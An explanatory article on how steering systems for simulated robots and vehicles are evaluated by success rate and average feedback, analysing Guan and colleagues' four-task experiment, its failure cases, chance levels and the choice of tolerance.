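# Success Rate and Average Feedback as Measures of Steered Behaviour in Simulated Agents

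## How a simulated agent is steered and how the result is scored

A simulated agent is a program that controls a body, such as a legged robot or a car, inside a physics simulator. Much research on such agents concerns whether they can do a task at all, such as walking without falling, lifting an object or changing lanes. Other work concerns how they do it. A user may want a robot to move more gently or more quickly, but may not know how to write that as a formula. In a steering system, the user asks for more or less of some quality until the behaviour suits them. Researchers commonly judge these systems by two numbers. Success rate is the share of attempts that end in the behaviour the user wanted, and average feedback is the average number of corrections the user had to give to get there.

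*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a two-legged household robot whose owner would like a softer gait with shorter steps at night, while the household is asleep. *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (Watanabe, Miki and colleagues, 2025) reports that loud walking is also one of the main concerns among users of aibo, Sony's robot dog.

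### Policy, rollout, reward and attribute

Guan and colleagues adapted their simulated robot from the walker in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a collection of benchmark tasks by Tassa, Doron and colleagues. The walker is a flat figure that moves only forward, backward, up and down. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), which uses the same body, lists the walker's controls as six joint torques and its observations as 24 numbers that give body orientations, torso height and joint velocities.

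A policy is the rule that turns the agent's current state into its next action. For the walker, the policy takes in the 24 numbers at each time step and outputs six torques. One run of the policy is a rollout, the record of its states and actions is a trajectory, and a short stretch of that record is a clip. A reward is a function that scores each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the total score over a rollout. If the reward rises with the forward speed of the torso, the walker learns to run. It may slam its feet into the floor in a way no person would, because the reward has no term for how hard its feet land.

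An attribute is a nameable quality of behaviour that can be stronger or weaker, such as step size or softness of movement. The idea came from computer vision. In *Relative Attributes* (2011), Devi Parikh and Kristen Grauman learned a ranking function for each attribute, which could rank a new image as more or less smiling than others. They objected to labels that force a face to be either "smiling" or "not smiling". Guan and colleagues applied the idea to behaviour, where an attribute may be visible in a single frame of a walking robot, like step size, or only over several frames, like softness.

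### From comparisons of clips to a reward

A person who cannot write a reward function can still watch two clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that a neural network can learn a usable reward function from such choices. They asked people for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

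The link between choices and reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Let $r$ be the reward that the network assigns to one step, and let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be its totals over clips A and B. The model's probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}, \qquad R_A = \sum_t r(s_t^A, a_t^A).$$

Suppose clip A shows the walker striding and clip B shows it padding along, and the untrained reward gives them totals of 1.5 and 0.5. Then $P(A \succ B) = 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65)$, or about 0.73. Only the gap between the totals matters, so 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same answer. Now the owner picks B, to which the model had given a probability of 0.27. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the owner's choice, here $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, so it lowers A's total and raises B's. If the totals move to 1.1 and 0.9, the probability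 of B rises to 0.45 and the penalty falls to 0.80. Over many pairs, the network learns a reward that makes the owner's choices likely, and reinforcement learning can then maximise that reward.

The drawback is that the method needs many answers. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their paid raters took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips took 900. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) aims to get more from each answer. Its agent explores by itself before asking anything, so that its first clips vary enough to be worth comparing, and it rescores all its past experience whenever the reward changes. Even so, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) stress in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from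 Comparative Language Feedback* that a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. An owner who picks clip B may have liked the soft landing, the short stride or the slower pace, but the label is the same in each case.

### The steering loop

Guan and colleagues instead let the owner name the quality to change. Their system shows one clip, and an owner who is not satisfied names an attribute and a direction, such as softness and "more". The system changes the reward to match, finds a behaviour that scores well under the new reward, and shows that. This repeats until the owner accepts the result. The system can find a new behaviour by training the policy further or by searching ready-made rollouts for the one with the highest score.

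The reward has to encode an attribute such as softness before an end user can steer the agent with it. Guan (2023), in a summary of *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, therefore distinguishes agent builders from end users. Agent builders, such as the engineers of a car or a robot, label example clips once and train a reward that accepts requests about attributes. Each end user then steers the agent starting from that same trained reward.

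This division of labour probably explains more of the saving than the richer message does. With two attributes and two directions, a correction selects one of four possible messages, so it carries at most two bits, compared with one for a comparison. That difference alone could not reduce hundreds of answers to a handful. The builders' labels already define what softness looks like, so the owner only has to say how much of it they want.

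Later systems keep the same loop but accept less restricted language. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robot carries out its current best plan, a person objects with a sentence such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a language model edits the list of features the reward depends on. The model might add distance to the laptop, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove a feature for a bowl that no longer matters.

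### The global-ranking method

Guan and colleagues built two kinds of reward for the loop. The global-ranking method, which they call RBA-Global, starts with a strength estimator. For each attribute, builders rank clips, for example from least to most soft. A network then learns to give every clip a score that matches the ranking. The training formula is Bradley–Terry again, except that "A is softer than B" replaces "the user prefers A to B". With two attributes, each clip has two scores.

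The next step is to train a reward that takes a target vector, with one wanted score per attribute, and is higher for behaviour closer to that target. If the target is 8 for softness and −6 for step size, a clip with scores (7, −4) is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.2$ away, while a clip with scores (8, 3) is 9 away. The first clip should get the higher reward, even though the second has exactly the right softness. To train the reward, the program draws three clips from the dataset, uses the scores of one as the target, and labels whichever of the other two is closer as better. If the distances are nearly equal, it gives no label. This stage needs no human judgements because the strength estimator supplies the scores.

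The owner never sees these scores. A binary search turns the owner's "more" and "less" into target scores. Its starting bounds are the lowest and highest scores in the dataset, perhaps −16 and 16 for softness, and the target for the first clip is the midpoint, 0. If the owner says "softer", the lower bound moves up to 0 and the next target is 8. If that is too soft, the upper bound drops to 8 and the next target is 4. Each answer halves the interval, so four answers leave a sixteenth of the original range.

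### The local-change method

The local-change method, RBA-Local, computes its reward from the clip just shown, the attribute the owner named, and the direction of change, without using scores or a target vector. The reward should favour a clip that differs from the one shown by a small but noticeable amount in that attribute, and by as little as possible in everything else. If the walker has just taken long, hard strides and the owner says "softer", the behaviour with the highest reward is a slightly softer walk with the same long stride.

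Builders train this reward on pairs of clips in which the later clip shows such a small change. They again use the Bradley–Terry formula to train the network to prefer the later clip to clips drawn at random from the dataset, most of which will have changed too much, too little, or in the wrong attribute.

The global-ranking method needs a fixed list of attributes, since the target vector has a slot for each. The local-change method handles one attribute at a time, so in principle the list can grow without limit. But it can only move towards a distant target in small steps, and builders have to choose its training pairs carefully, without an objective rule for what counts as a small change. To learn two attributes together, the global-ranking method needed around 200 labelled clips and the local-change method around 200 pairs.

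Guan and colleagues compared both methods with a preference baseline, which learns a reward for each target by asking the user to choose the better of two clips. It uses the algorithms of Christiano and colleagues and of *PEBBLE*. The baseline needs no list of attributes, so it can in principle serve a user who wants behaviour they can't name. But the user has to teach it everything about the target, and this teaching is of little use to the next user, who may want something else.

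### Success rate and average feedback in symbols

A trial is one attempt to reach one target, from the first clip to success or to the end of the feedback budget. Let there be $N$ trials. In trial $i$ the user wants strength $g_{ik}$ of attribute $k$ and gives $f_i$ pieces of feedback, and the last behaviour shown is $\tau_i$. Write $m_k(\tau_i)$ for the measured strength of attribute $k$ in that behaviour, $\varepsilon_k$ for the tolerance, and $B$ for the budget. The trial is a success, $s_i = 1$, if

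$$|m_k(\tau_i) - g_{ik}| \le \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every attribute } k, \quad \text{and} \quad f_i \le B.$$

Otherwise $s_i = 0$. With $S = \sum_i s_i$ successes, the two measures are

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad \text{average feedback} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i f_i.$$

Suppose the owner tries five different night-time walks. Four succeed, after 3, 4, 2 and 5 corrections, and the fifth never reaches its destination. The success rate is 4/5 = 0.8 and the average feedback is 14/4 = 3.5. The average excludes the failed trial, so it is undefined if every trial fails.

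In the global-ranking and local-change methods, each attribute correction counts as one piece of feedback. In the preference baseline, each answered comparison does. The count excludes the builders' labels. Guan and colleagues ran 20 targets per task with a budget of 500, and set the tolerance to divide each attribute's range into roughly five to ten buckets.

Together, the two measures show a robot's owner whether it will end up walking quietly and how much effort it will take to get there. Success rate alone would not distinguish a system that needs 400 answers from one that needs four. At three to five seconds an answer, 400 comparisons take 20 to 33 minutes of watching clips, for a single style of walking. Success rate is still needed because average feedback would not show which walks the owner could never get. Guan and colleagues' main claim is that around ten corrections are enough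 where the preference baseline needs over ten times as many, which an owner can understand without knowing what a reward is.

Other common scores are harder to interpret in practical terms. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, divides the agent's average total reward by that of an agent trained on the true reward. This ratio is sensible for comparing algorithms given a fixed number of answers, but an owner cannot tell from a score of 0.8 whether the footsteps will wake anyone. Yang and colleagues recorded people's ratings and time directly. Steering by phrases such as "move faster" earned ratings 23.9% higher than pairwise comparison did, and was 11.3% more time-efficient. Success rate and average feedback stand in for these two measures when no people take part in the test.

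### From a satisfied user to a successful trial

Four things link "the owner is satisfied" to "the trial is a success": the attribute, the proxy measure, the tolerance and the scripted user.

The owner may want nobody to wake up, but can steer the walker only through the attributes its builders included, here softness and step size.

Softness is measured through a proxy, a physical quantity that takes its place, because a simulator does not output softness itself. Guan and colleagues used the walker's moving speed and the landing speed of its feet. Watanabe and colleagues also chose foot speed at contact, reasoning that part of the foot's kinetic energy turns into sound. Their training cut this speed from 0.417 to 0.123 metres per second in simulation, and the real aibo walked more quietly than it did under Sony's own controllers. In *QuietWalk*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used force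 instead. They estimated how hard each foot of a humanoid robot presses on the floor, penalised the square of that force, and lowered the real robot's mean noise by about 7 decibels at a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second.

A behaviour counts as a success if its measured distance from the target is within the tolerance. For example, if the target softness is 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.10, a walk measured at 0.68 is a success and one at 0.72 is a failure.

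The scripted user is a program that gives feedback in place of a person. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues explain that researchers rely on such programs because evaluation with real people is too slow for testing many algorithms, and because nobody can check the result against a person's true reward. Their scripted teachers can be perfectly consistent or can err in chosen ways, for example by flipping one answer in ten or giving more weight to the end of a clip. Some evidence supports using scripted users for comparisons. On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as computed ones to equally efficient, except on one task where the humans did better. For steering, the script needs only the target and the proxy measure. If the target softness is 0.60 and the walker shows 0.40, the script answers "softer". Guan and colleagues based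 their walker's simulated user on foot landing speed and moving speed, the same quantities that represented softness in the reward's training data.

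## The four-task experiment: walker, arm, lane change and snake

Guan and colleagues tested the global-ranking method, the local-change method and the preference baseline on four simulated tasks with nine attributes in all, using feedback from scripted users. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

### The tasks and their attributes

The walker can represent a sneaking animated character or a home robot. Its two attributes, described earlier, are step size and softness. Softness is measured by moving speed and foot landing speed.

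In the arm task, a simulated arm lifts an object, and the user can change how fast it moves and how unstable the movement is. An animator may want a character to wobble, as children and older people often do when they lift something heavy. Guan and colleagues built this task on the manipulator in *DeepMind Control Suite*. They programmed the arm's motion by hand and added controlled amounts of random noise, so they knew how unstable the movement was. A single state does not reveal a wobble, because a shaking arm can pass through the same position as a steady one, so they joined five consecutive states into one input.

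In the lane-change task, the user rides in a cab whose driving is uncomfortable. The two attributes are the sharpness of steering and the distance to the following car when the cab starts to change lanes. The simulator is a modified copy of highway-env, an open-source road simulator by Edouard Leurent. The copy's entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of research software, *Customized Highway Env*, describes it as made for this experiment. Guan and colleagues included the task to check that their methods still work when the learned reward takes images as input.

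The snake uses concertina locomotion, bunching its body into bends and then stretching out. Its three attributes are the width of the bend (the greatest width the snake occupies), how far it compresses its body, and its speed. Guan and colleagues do not name a simulator for this task.

All the clips came from motions the researchers had programmed by hand or from policies they had trained with elaborate reward functions and fixed constraints. The researchers could therefore produce a wide range of styles before any user took part, and the experiment tests how quickly a user can reach one of them. Anyone working with an unfamiliar body would first have to collect such clips. Guan and colleagues suggest using existing recordings, such as the Waymo Open Dataset of road traffic and large collections of motion clips. They trained on clips that contain states but no actions, because recordings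 often lack actions.

### Targets, tolerance and the strengthened baseline

Guan and colleagues drew the 20 targets for each task at random, and none of them appeared in the dataset.

With five to ten buckets per attribute, each bucket is 0.1 to 0.2 wide on the walker's 0-to-1 proxy scale. A target with two attributes, such as the walker's, is one of 25 to 100 combinations of buckets. A snake target has three attributes, so it is one of 125 to 1,000. If behaviours were spread evenly over the combinations, a random behaviour would match a given walker target 1% to 4% of the time and a given snake target less than 1% of the time.

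The experiment favoured the preference baseline in several ways. This baseline normally retrains the policy by reinforcement learning as the reward changes, so a walker would have to learn to walk while the reward was still changing. Guan and colleagues instead gave it the policies that produced their own dataset. After each answer, the program sampled many rollouts from those policies and showed the one with the highest reward. They also tried several ways of choosing which clips to compare, considered reusing reward models from earlier training, and reported only the baseline's best performance.

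The global-ranking and local-change methods each come in two versions, which differ in how the network receives the attribute. The standard version uses the attribute's position in a fixed list. The language version, which Guan and colleagues mark with an L, uses a sentence embedding, the 768 numbers that a pretrained language model computes from a description such as "softness of movement". The user has the same options in both versions and cannot phrase requests freely in either. Guan and colleagues say that they use the embedding only as an alternative to the list position, and that future work could make better use of its meaning.

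### Results

Each cell of the table gives the success rate, then the average feedback with its standard deviation in brackets. The figures come from Guan and colleagues.

| Method | Walker | Arm | Lane change | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-ranking (RBA-Global) | 1.00; 3.75 (1.47) | 1.00; 2.80 (1.21) | 0.95; 3.95 (2.43) | 0.85; 4.17 (1.85) |
| Global-ranking, language (RBA-Global-L) | 0.95; 3.78 (2.25) | 1.00; 2.50 (1.32) | 1.00; 3.05 (2.06) | 0.80; 6.38 (5.03) |
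| Local-change (RBA-Local) | 0.95; 5.47 (3.52) | 0.70; 12.23 (5.75) | 0.70; 7.07 (3.49) | 0.55; 6.45 (3.82) |
| Local-change, language (RBA-Local-L) | 0.90; 5.16 (3.08) | 0.80; 10.75 (6.35) | 0.90; 5.78 (4.04) | 0.60; 4.17 (2.11) |
| Preference baseline (PbRL) | 1.00; 84.6 (79.87) | 0.60; 159.5 (188.87) | 1.00; 162.3 (184) | 0.05; none given |

The attribute methods need far less feedback than the baseline, averaging between 2.5 and 12.2 corrections compared with 85 to 162 labels. The smallest and largest ratios are both on the arm, where the baseline needs 13 times as much feedback as the local-change method and 64 times as much as the language version of the global-ranking method. Guan and colleagues' summary figure of about ten corrections, if anything, overstates the feedback their methods need, since 14 of the 16 averages are below ten.

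The success rates are less one-sided. Over all 80 trials, the global-ranking method reached 76 targets and its language version 75. The local-change method reached 58 and its language version 64. The baseline reached 53, with all its failures on the arm and the snake. Its only weakness on the walker and the lane change is the number of answers it needs. For the lane change, a cab rider would have to choose between the baseline, which succeeded every time after about 160 answers, and the local-change method, which took about seven corrections but failed in six of 20 trials. One trial changes a success rate by 0.05, so the smallest gaps in the table mean little.

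The baseline's feedback counts also vary widely. On the arm and the lane change, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since a count must lie between zero and the budget of 500, many of the successful trials must have ended well below the average and some far above it. A user of the baseline could not predict from the average of 162 whether a session would take a few minutes or most of an hour. The global-ranking method varies less, with a standard deviation of 39% to 62% of its mean.

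A rough calculation suggests that the global-ranking method, when it succeeds, needs about as few corrections as binary search allows. Suppose that target strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that a behaviour succeeds if it lies within half a bucket of the target. With five buckets, that distance is 0.1. The first behaviour shown has strength 0.5, which is close enough for the 20% of targets between 0.4 and 0.6. One correction moves the search to 0.25 or 0.75 and reaches another 40% of targets. A second correction reaches 35%, and a third reaches the last 5%. The expected number of corrections per attribute is

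$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 3 = 1.25,$$

or 2.5 for two attributes. With ten buckets, the same method gives about 1.93 per attribute and 3.85 for two. On the three tasks with two attributes, the two versions of the global-ranking method averaged between 2.5 and 3.95. At this tolerance, then, a better reward could raise the success rate but could hardly reduce the average feedback.

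The local-change method moves in small steps and has no such shortcut. On the arm, it took over four times as many corrections as the global-ranking method.

Every method had its lowest success rate on the snake. The baseline reached one target in 20, and Guan and colleagues give no average for it. The snake's third attribute probably explains part of the difficulty, since it multiplies the number of possible targets by five to ten and gives each trial one more way to fail. But the snake also differs from the other tasks in its body and data. Running the snake with only two attributes would have separated these causes.

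### The cost of the builders' labels

Average feedback leaves out the builders' labels, which the preference baseline does not need.

Guan and colleagues trained the networks on different numbers of examples and tested them on held-out clips to find out how many labels the builders need. For the global-ranking method, they measured how often the strength estimator ordered two clips correctly. For the local-change method, they measured how often the reward picked out the intended edited clip. These tests produced the figures of about 200 labelled clips and about 200 pairs for two attributes. Guan and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures, because a place in a ranking and a hand-picked before-and-after pair are different kinds of label.

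They reply to the objection about cost that the builders pay it once and that it is spread over all later users. Their own results make it possible to estimate how many users that takes. Let $L$ be the number of judgements the builders make, $F_p$ the average feedback of the preference baseline and $F_a$ that of the attribute method. The attribute method becomes cheaper overall after $n$ targets, where

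$$L + nF_a < nF_p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n > \frac{L}{F_p - F_a}.$$

If each of the 200 clips requires one judgement, the global-ranking method makes up for those 200 judgements after three targets on the walker, since $200/(84.6 - 3.75) \approx 2.5$, and after two on the arm and the lane change.

However, one judgement per clip is an optimistic estimate. Fully sorting 200 clips by comparing them in pairs takes at least $\log_2(200!) \approx 1{,}245$ comparisons for each attribute. With two attributes, the break-even point rises to 31 targets on the walker and 16 on the other two tasks. The real number of judgements probably lies between these estimates, because builders supply several ordered sequences of clips and need not rank everything in one list, as Guan and colleagues explain in their summary.

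The reply is therefore convincing for a company with thousands of riders, but much weaker for a laboratory that wants one particular walk, because 85 comparisons take less work than 200 labels. The reply also depends on later users wanting the attributes the builders chose. A rider who dislikes hard braking gains nothing from labels about steering. The agent's body must also stay much the same as in the dataset, so a new robot may need new clips and labels.

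To try to avoid labelling altogether, Guan and colleagues applied C-DSVAE to their clips. This neural network learns without labels to describe a sequence through separate underlying factors. It grouped clips that looked alike, but it had difficulty with subtle differences and did not put the behaviours in a meaningful order, which is needed when a user asks for "more" of something. In the summary, they name reducing the annotation burden on builders as a goal for future work.

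### Failures near the extremes

Both attribute methods fail more often when the target is close to either end of an attribute's range, such as a very soft or very reckless walk. If target strengths are spread evenly, 36% of targets with two attributes have at least one in the top or bottom tenth of its range. With three attributes, the share is 49%, which may be another reason the snake is hard.

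Guan and colleagues show one walker trial in which the global-ranking method stalls. The user wants longer steps, and the binary search raises the target score for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps do not get longer. The search works only if a higher target score produces a stronger attribute.

The two scores also imply an upper bound of about $18.62 + 0.11 = 18.73$, because the search had just moved halfway to that bound. However often the user asked for longer steps after that, the target could not pass 18.73. The search can start again with a higher bound, and Guan and colleagues mention going beyond the strongest behaviour in the dataset, though the procedure is then no longer a binary search. The reward would also have to handle targets unlike any it was trained on.

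A similar stall occurred in the lane-change task. When the measured sharpness of steering was 0.09, close to the gentlest possible, the agent failed to increase its distance to the following car.

The local-change method fails in a simpler way, by sometimes returning the behaviour it has just shown. In the walker example, the robot was taking very long steps, with a measured step size of 0.954. When the user asked for a softer walk, the method returned the same walk. This failure tends to persist because repeating "softer" for the same clip produces an identical reward, so the same behaviour scores highest again. A person might get around this by asking for shorter steps, then softer ones, then longer ones. But a script that compares each attribute with its target would not ask for shorter steps when the step size is already right.

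In both the lane-change and the local-change example, one attribute is near its limit when a request about the other fails. Physics may partly explain the walker's failure, since a long stride is probably harder to land softly. Steering and following distance have no such obvious connection. A shortage of examples could explain both cases. If 200 clips were spread evenly over two attributes, only about two would have both attributes in their top tenth.

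### Tracing the failures to the reward

The global-ranking method has two learned parts, and either could cause a stall. The strength estimator might give very long steps the wrong score. Alternatively, the scores might be right, but the reward might not be higher for behaviour that matches them.

To separate these explanations, Guan and colleagues plotted the estimator's scores against the proxy measures. The scores rose with the measured strength, even at the extremes, and in some cases almost in a straight line. They concluded that the estimator works and that the reward causes most of the failures. They were not surprised, because the estimator has to learn only one ordering of clips for each attribute, from least to most. The reward has to learn a different ordering for every target, since the best clip for a target of 5 is a poor one for a target of 15, and there are almost infinitely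 many targets.

The reward's training supports their conclusion. The program skips pairs of clips that are almost equally far from a target, so the reward isn't trained on very fine distinctions. A change in the target from 18.51 to 18.62 may be too small to affect which behaviour the reward ranks highest.

But this diagnosis depends on ruling out the estimator, and the plot does not fully do that. Scores can rise steadily over the whole range and still be too noisy to separate two clips 0.11 apart. Guan and colleagues also cut off all scores at −20 and 20, and a score of 18.6 is close to the upper limit. A more direct test would remove the learned reward and choose the rollout whose estimated scores are nearest to the target. If the stalls disappeared, that would show the learned reward had caused them. Guan and colleagues discuss a reward computed from this distance, but they set it aside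 because a single score at the end of a rollout is usually hard for reinforcement learning to optimise. A search through existing rollouts would avoid that difficulty.

The local-change method has no separate estimator to check. Guan and colleagues suggest that its lower success rate comes partly from its more complex design, which includes an extra network that summarises the clip just shown. They do not test this explanation.

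For the global-ranking method, they propose better training procedures and more expressive networks for the reward. Their results include some evidence about larger networks, because the language versions use hidden layers of 1,024 units, twice as wide as those of the standard versions, to accommodate the longer description of each attribute. The wider global-ranking network reached 75 targets and the narrower one 76. The input changed along with the width, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, but it gives no sign that a wider network would fix the stalls.

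## The same four tasks with a narrower definition of success

In the first test, the success window covered a fifth to a tenth of an attribute's range, so an attribute could miss its target by a fair margin and still count as right. To find out whether their methods could control behaviour more precisely, Guan and colleagues tested all five again with five to ten times as many buckets. Each attribute then had 25 to 100 buckets, so a walk's softness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, had to fall within a window 0.01 to 0.04 wide.

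### Success rates at the two tolerances

Each cell gives the success rate in the first test and then in the stricter one. The figures come from Guan and colleagues.

| Method | Walker | Arm | Lane change | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-ranking | 1.00 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 0.80 | 0.95 → 0.60 | 0.85 → 0.55 |
| Global-ranking, language | 0.95 → 0.75 | 1.00 → 0.75 | 1.00 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.25 |
| Local-change | 0.95 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.45 | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
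| Local-change, language | 0.90 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.30 | 0.90 → 0.40 | 0.60 → 0.50 |
| Preference baseline | 1.00 → 0.35 | 0.60 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 0.35 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

Over all 80 trials, the global-ranking method fell from 76 successes to 53 and its language version from 75 to 49. The local-change method fell from 58 to 28 and its language version from 64 to 32. The preference baseline fell the most, from 53 to 18. The successful trials also mostly took more feedback than before.

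The five methods keep the same overall order, but some of the earlier comparisons change. On the walker and the lane change, the baseline had at least matched the global-ranking method's success rate. In the stricter test, the baseline reaches seven of 20 targets on each task, while the global-ranking method reaches 14 on the walker and 12 on the lane change.

The local-change method's losses probably come in part from the size of its steps. Suppose that each request changes softness by about 0.10. A walker moving in such steps will always land in a window 0.20 wide, but it will land in one 0.04 wide only 40% of the time. Otherwise it steps over the target, and the next request takes it back. With two attributes to get right, the chance falls to 16%. Real steps vary in size, so a long trial may still succeed, but builders trained this reward to make changes large enough to notice, and the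 narrow window may be smaller than those changes.

On the snake, the global-ranking language version scored higher than the local-change version in the first test (0.80 to 0.60) but lower in the second (0.25 to 0.50). Twenty trials are too few to confirm this reversal. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as the first would still appear about 30% of the time, and one at least as large as the second about 20% of the time.

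### What a pass/fail threshold discards

The walker's success rate under the global-ranking method is 1.00 or 0.70, depending on the tolerance, and neither figure is more correct. Every method in the table would have a success rate of 1 with a wide enough tolerance and 0 with a narrow enough one. "The robot reaches 90% of its targets" therefore has no meaning until the tolerance is known.

Even with a stated tolerance, the rate hides how large the errors are. Take two invented methods, each with five trials and a tolerance of 0.10 on the softness scale:

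| | Distance from the target in each trial | Average distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.11 | 0.038 | 0.8 |
| Method B | 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.70 | 0.206 | 0.8 |

At a tolerance of 0.10, both methods have a success rate of 0.8, although an owner who wants a quiet house would always choose Method A. Method A is nearly exact on four walks and narrowly misses on the other, while Method B barely succeeds on four and is far off on the fifth. With a tolerance of 0.05, A would still score 0.8 but B would score 0. At 0.12, A would score 1 and B would score 0.8.

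One remedy is to record the margin as well as the verdict. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, describe a tool that does this for simulated robots. The evaluator writes each requirement as a formula, and the tool returns a signed score, which is positive if the robot meets the requirement and negative if it does not. For a joint whose torque must stay within 12 newton metres, the score is 12 minus the size of the torque command. If several requirements must hold together, the combined score is the lowest of the individual ones. In the notation used earlier for success rate, the same rule gives each steering trial the margin

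$$\rho_i = \min_k \big(\varepsilon_k - |m_k(\tau_i) - g_{ik}|\big).$$

If the tolerance is 0.10 for both attributes, and a walk misses its softness target by 0.04 and its step-size target by 0.13, the margins are 0.06 for softness and −0.03 for step size. The trial's margin is the smaller of the two, −0.03, so it failed on step size. A tolerance of 0.13 would have made it a success.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of tests of robot arms. A policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. The paper also found that graded scores can distinguish two policies in fewer trials than pass/fail scores, which matters when each trial uses a real robot.

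Still, these arguments support using other measures alongside the success rate, not dropping it. *RoboEval* (2025), a benchmark for robot manipulation, calls binary success an incomplete measure and adds measures of fluency, precision and coordination. Yet success rate differed more between policies, relative to its average, than any other measure in the benchmark.

### How often chance alone would succeed

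A wide tolerance also makes it easier to succeed by luck. A program with no learned reward could show the user random clips one at a time until one matched the target. If behaviours were spread evenly across the combinations of buckets, the program would need an average of 25 to 100 clips to match a walker, arm or lane-change target, and 125 to 1,000 to match a snake target.

The preference baseline averaged 85 labels on the walker, which is within the range for random clips. It averaged about 160 on both the arm and the lane change, which is worse than that range, even though it should have learned something from each label.

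The spread of the baseline's counts is also consistent with the labels hardly helping. When each attempt has the same small chance of success, the standard deviation of the waiting time is almost equal to its mean. The baseline's standard deviations are 94% to 118% of its means. This is only a hint, because other processes can produce such a spread.

The number of attempts matters too. Guan and colleagues stopped the attribute methods after 30 corrections and the baseline after 500 labels. With $K$ equally likely combinations of buckets, the chance that at least one of $n$ random clips matches the target is

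$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n.$$

The stricter test raises $K$ from 25–100 to 625–10,000 for two attributes, and from 125–1,000 to 15,625–1,000,000 for three. The resulting chance levels are as follows.

| Random clips shown | Attributes | First test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | two | 26% to 71% | 0.3% to 5% |
| 30 | three | 3% to 21% | under 0.2% |
| 500 | two | over 99% | 5% to 55% |
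| 500 | three | 39% to 98% | 3% or less |

In the first test, the local-change method reached 70% of its targets on the arm, after about 12 corrections on average. With five buckets per attribute, random clips would reach 71% within the same budget, and the successful trials would take 12 or 13 clips on average. With ten buckets, random clips would reach only 26%. So the first test cannot show whether the method steers the arm better than chance. The stricter test can show this, because the method still reached 45% of targets where random clips would reach at most 5%.

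The global-ranking method clearly beats chance at both tolerances. In the first test, its two versions averaged no more than four corrections on the tasks with two attributes, where random clips would need at least 25 attempts. The baseline doesn't clearly beat chance in either test. On the tasks with two attributes, its success rates under the stricter definition, 15% to 35%, fall within the range for 500 random clips. This weakens the claim that attribute methods need over ten times less feedback than the baseline, since the baseline may be a poor comparison. Compared with random clips, the global-ranking method would need between 6 and 40 times less feedback.

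All these chance levels assume that the clips spread evenly over the combinations, that each clip is a fresh draw, and that the success window is one bucket wide. If the tolerance is a whole bucket on either side of the target, the window is twice as wide and a match on two attributes is about four times as likely. If the clips bunch together, targets in crowded regions come up quickly and others almost never do. The baseline failed on eight of 20 arm targets, which suggests that its clips were bunched, because 500 evenly spread clips would almost never miss a target. Or the baseline may have kept showing the same few clips because they kept the highest reward. Guan and colleagues report no baseline that presents clips at random, though they already had the rollouts to run one.

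A similar check changed the interpretation of a result in another field. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests monitors that try to locate the first error in a chain of reasoning. Counting guesses one step away as correct raised the monitors' scores by 0.111 in one condition and 0.139 in another, but it raised the score for a randomly placed guess by more, 0.136 and 0.185. After a correction for chance, the strict and loose scores were almost the same, so the increase did not show that many guesses had been nearly right. A steering experiment that reports two tolerances should likewise give the chance level for each.

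### Finer control than the training data contained

The success rates may be lower partly because the stricter test requires finer control than the training data supported. If 200 labelled clips were spread evenly over 625 to 10,000 combinations of buckets, 68% to 98% of the combinations would have no clip. The global-ranking reward also gets no labels for near-ties, the distinctions that matter most in the stricter test.

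Coarse training data would explain the lower success rates, but those rates would still matter to users, because a rider may feel differences between lane changes that the engineers never labelled. The training data did not set a hard limit, since the global-ranking method reached two thirds of the stricter targets. Builders could test whether coarse data is the cause by labelling more clips with smaller differences between them, retraining the reward and repeating the stricter test. If success rates barely rose, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the reward's training or in a shortage of rollouts close enough to the target.

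### Choosing a tolerance

Whether 0.70 or 1.00 better describes the walker depends on how precise its owner needs it to be, which cannot be determined from the number of buckets. One better basis for choosing a tolerance is the smallest difference that people notice. A narrower tolerance would count as failures differences that the owner cannot notice and so has no reason to correct.

This threshold depends on the robot and on how closely people look. In *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (2018), people compared two ways of generating a robot's movements. On a humanoid robot, 67% saw no difference and 13% saw only a minor one. People saw more of a difference on an industrial arm, rating it 4.3 on average, against 1.6 for the humanoid. But the humanoid's rating rose to 4.0 in a second phase, when people looked more closely. The study had only 15 participants, but it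 suggests that a tolerance measured on one robot may not suit another, and that owners may become harder to please after living with a robot for months.

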